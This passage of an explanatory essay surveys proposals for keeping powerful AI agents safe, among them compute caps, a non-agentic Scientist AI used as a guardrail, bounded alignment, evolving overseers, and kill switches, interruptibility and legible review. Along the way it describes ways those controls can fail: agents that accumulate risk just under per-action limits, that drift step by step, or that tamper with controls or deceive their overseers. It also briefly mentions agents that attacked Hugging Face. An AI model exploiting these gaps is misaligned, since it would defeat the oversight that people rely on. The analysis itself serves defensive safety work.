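Aguirre favors regulation. He thinks the greatest danger comes from systems that are all three of highly autonomous, general and intelligent, and that developers should avoid combining these properties at or above the level of the most capable humans. A system with only one or two of them could still be very powerful. AlphaZero, for example, plays at a superhuman level without help, but it can do nothing else.

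Aguirre calls the permitted systems Tool AI and expects them to speed up medicine and science. People could also combine several tools into a larger system, as long as they kept control of it. To enforce the restriction, he proposes that governments

- track the computing power that companies use to train and run AI systems,
- cap both amounts,
- make developers strictly liable for harm from systems that combine the three properties, with protection from this liability for more limited systems, and
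- require stronger safety guarantees for riskier systems.

He considers this practical because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. The plan would not solve the problem of understanding a highly capable general agent, but people would not have to rely on a solution.

The boundary may be hard to maintain because developers can easily add autonomy. A short program can turn a chat system into an agent by feeding the language model's output back to it and letting it run commands. Better code around the same model can also make it much more capable, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. A cap on training would not prevent such a gain, although a cap on running the model might limit it.

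In 2025, Aguirre could still say that existing systems lacked at least one of the three properties. The agents that attacked Hugging Face a year later showed a good deal of all three. They may not have reached the level he has in mind, but regulators would need a way to measure how close such systems are to it.

### Predicting without acting

In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed building a non-agentic system called Scientist AI. It would explain observations and answer questions about them, but would have no goals to pursue in the world. One part would produce theories to explain the data, and another would use these theories to answer questions, with probabilities that reflect the uncertainty in its answers. The system could help human scientists or serve as a guardrail, checking the actions of a separate agent.

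The design is meant to remove the unknown goal by separating knowledge from motivation. The two are distinct in principle, but the proposal was a research plan and did not demonstrate that a very capable predictor would remain without goals.

Using it as a guardrail would also require care. Suppose that it blocks any action with more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of serious harm. If an agent takes 10,000 independent actions just below this limit, the chance of at least one serious harm is

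$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

The guardrail would therefore have to limit an agent's total risk as well as the risk of each action. Its estimates would also have to be accurate for rare events, about which it would have little data.

Another difficulty is that people may ask a predictor for plans. *Tools want to become agents*, a forum essay, argues that the best plan for reaching a goal uses the most effective resources available, and that the AI system itself is one of these. A planning tool with no desire for power might therefore still recommend that its users let it act as an agent, because that advice could be correct.

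A system that only estimates the results of plans people write would avoid this problem, but people would have to think of the plans. If they automate that step and act on whichever plan scores best, the complete system is an agent, even though its predictor is not.

### Accepting limits

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that no design can make a powerful general agent fully controllable. He thinks a universally aligned, explainable and trustworthy agent is no more realistic than a person with those qualities. His alternative, bounded alignment, requires only that an agent's behaviour be almost always acceptable to almost everyone it affects.

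Minai argues that a safe agent should be obedient, honest, reliable and transparent, while a capable one needs autonomy, creativity, flexibility, its own motivation and the ability to keep learning. He thinks even a robot waiter would need all the qualities of a capable agent to cope with unexpected situations. But those qualities would also let an agent deceive or disobey people, and continued learning could erase whatever good behaviour it started with.

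He therefore suggests making agents more like animals and humans, so that people can understand them more easily. Agents would learn values in stages from the beginning of training, as children do. He compares the current practice of training a capable model and correcting it afterwards to civilising an adult who was raised by wolves. Brown and Young's results slightly support this idea, because preferences that persist through later training could include good ones.

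Minai reaches his conclusion partly by defining general intelligence as an autonomous agent's ability to exploit its environment on its own behalf. By that definition, a general agent has its own interests. XLand agents can take on many tasks without any apparent interests beyond the goal in their input, and language-model agents do useful work on goals that people assign. These systems are much more limited than the ones Minai has in mind, but they show that an agent can have broad skills without being self-motivated.

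Human standards may also be too low for machines. If a million copies of an agent each took 100 actions a day and 99.99% of those actions were acceptable, 10,000 actions a day would still be unacceptable. If the copies share a flaw, many of those failures could happen at once, whereas people's mistakes are usually less correlated.

### Overseeing an agent that changes

If an agent keeps learning after release, its developers need to keep checking it. Sheth and colleagues propose tests that change with the system's abilities, and an overseer that learns alongside it and could itself be open-ended. They also suggest a second open-ended system that searches for harmful results the main one might produce, so that people can intervene if the main system's results start to resemble those harmful ones.

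The overseer might be as hard to predict as the system it oversees. KataGo remained vulnerable to new attackers even after training against earlier ones, and an overseer that had learned from every failure so far could similarly miss a new one.

Sheth and colleagues would therefore combine oversight with limits on the search. One limit caps the complexity of new results so that people can still understand them. Another allows only results within a distance $\varepsilon$ of familiar ones. If designers measure that distance from the last approved result, $n$ steps can take the system as far as $n\varepsilon$ from where it started. If they measure it from a fixed starting point, the system can't drift beyond $\varepsilon$, but it will eventually have little left to discover.

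*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026), a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report that sets out ten principles for managing AI agents. One principle, runtime assurance, is to check that an agent in use still has the properties its developers tested. Under this principle, monitors should run independently of the agent rather than rely on its own reports, and developers should save copies of its memory so that they can restore an earlier version.

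Interruptibility means that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent can't tamper with the controls. The controls should therefore run outside the agent's reasoning. Operators can respond in stages, first slowing the agent's use of tools, then cutting off sensitive resources, and shutting it down only if necessary. Some developers also recommend grouping actions so that people can undo them together. This would help with an unfinished database migration but not with an email that someone has already read.

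Minai, by contrast, calls kill switches futile and counterproductive. The disagreement is partly about what kind of agent to expect. He imagines millions of self-contained agents that roam the physical world and the internet, while most of the companion report's measures depend on somebody controlling the computers an agent runs on. When somebody does, an external switch is useful even if the agent's goals are unknown.

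Legibility means that people can understand an agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate steps, not just reconstruct them from a log. One proposal is to give reviewers a short package containing a summary of the plan, each tool's inputs and outputs, and signs of whether the agent followed its rules. Reviewers can then check the agent's own account against the tool records.

People also have limited attention. Casper and Mindermann report that users who receive too many approval requests start to accept them without looking. A reviewer who gets 200 requests in an hour has 18 seconds for each, but would have six minutes for each if only the ten riskiest needed approval. This helps only if the system can identify the risky requests. In data from Anthropic, experienced users approved actions automatically more often than other users but also interrupted their agents more often, so they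 hadn't just stopped paying attention.

The companion report draws mostly on current practice and existing research, and it says the evidence is stronger for some principles than for others. Its controls are meant for agents that malfunction or that someone has compromised or misused. The report doesn't cover agents that work exactly as engineered but effectively pursue the wrong goals, and it leaves the risks of self-improving agents to future work.
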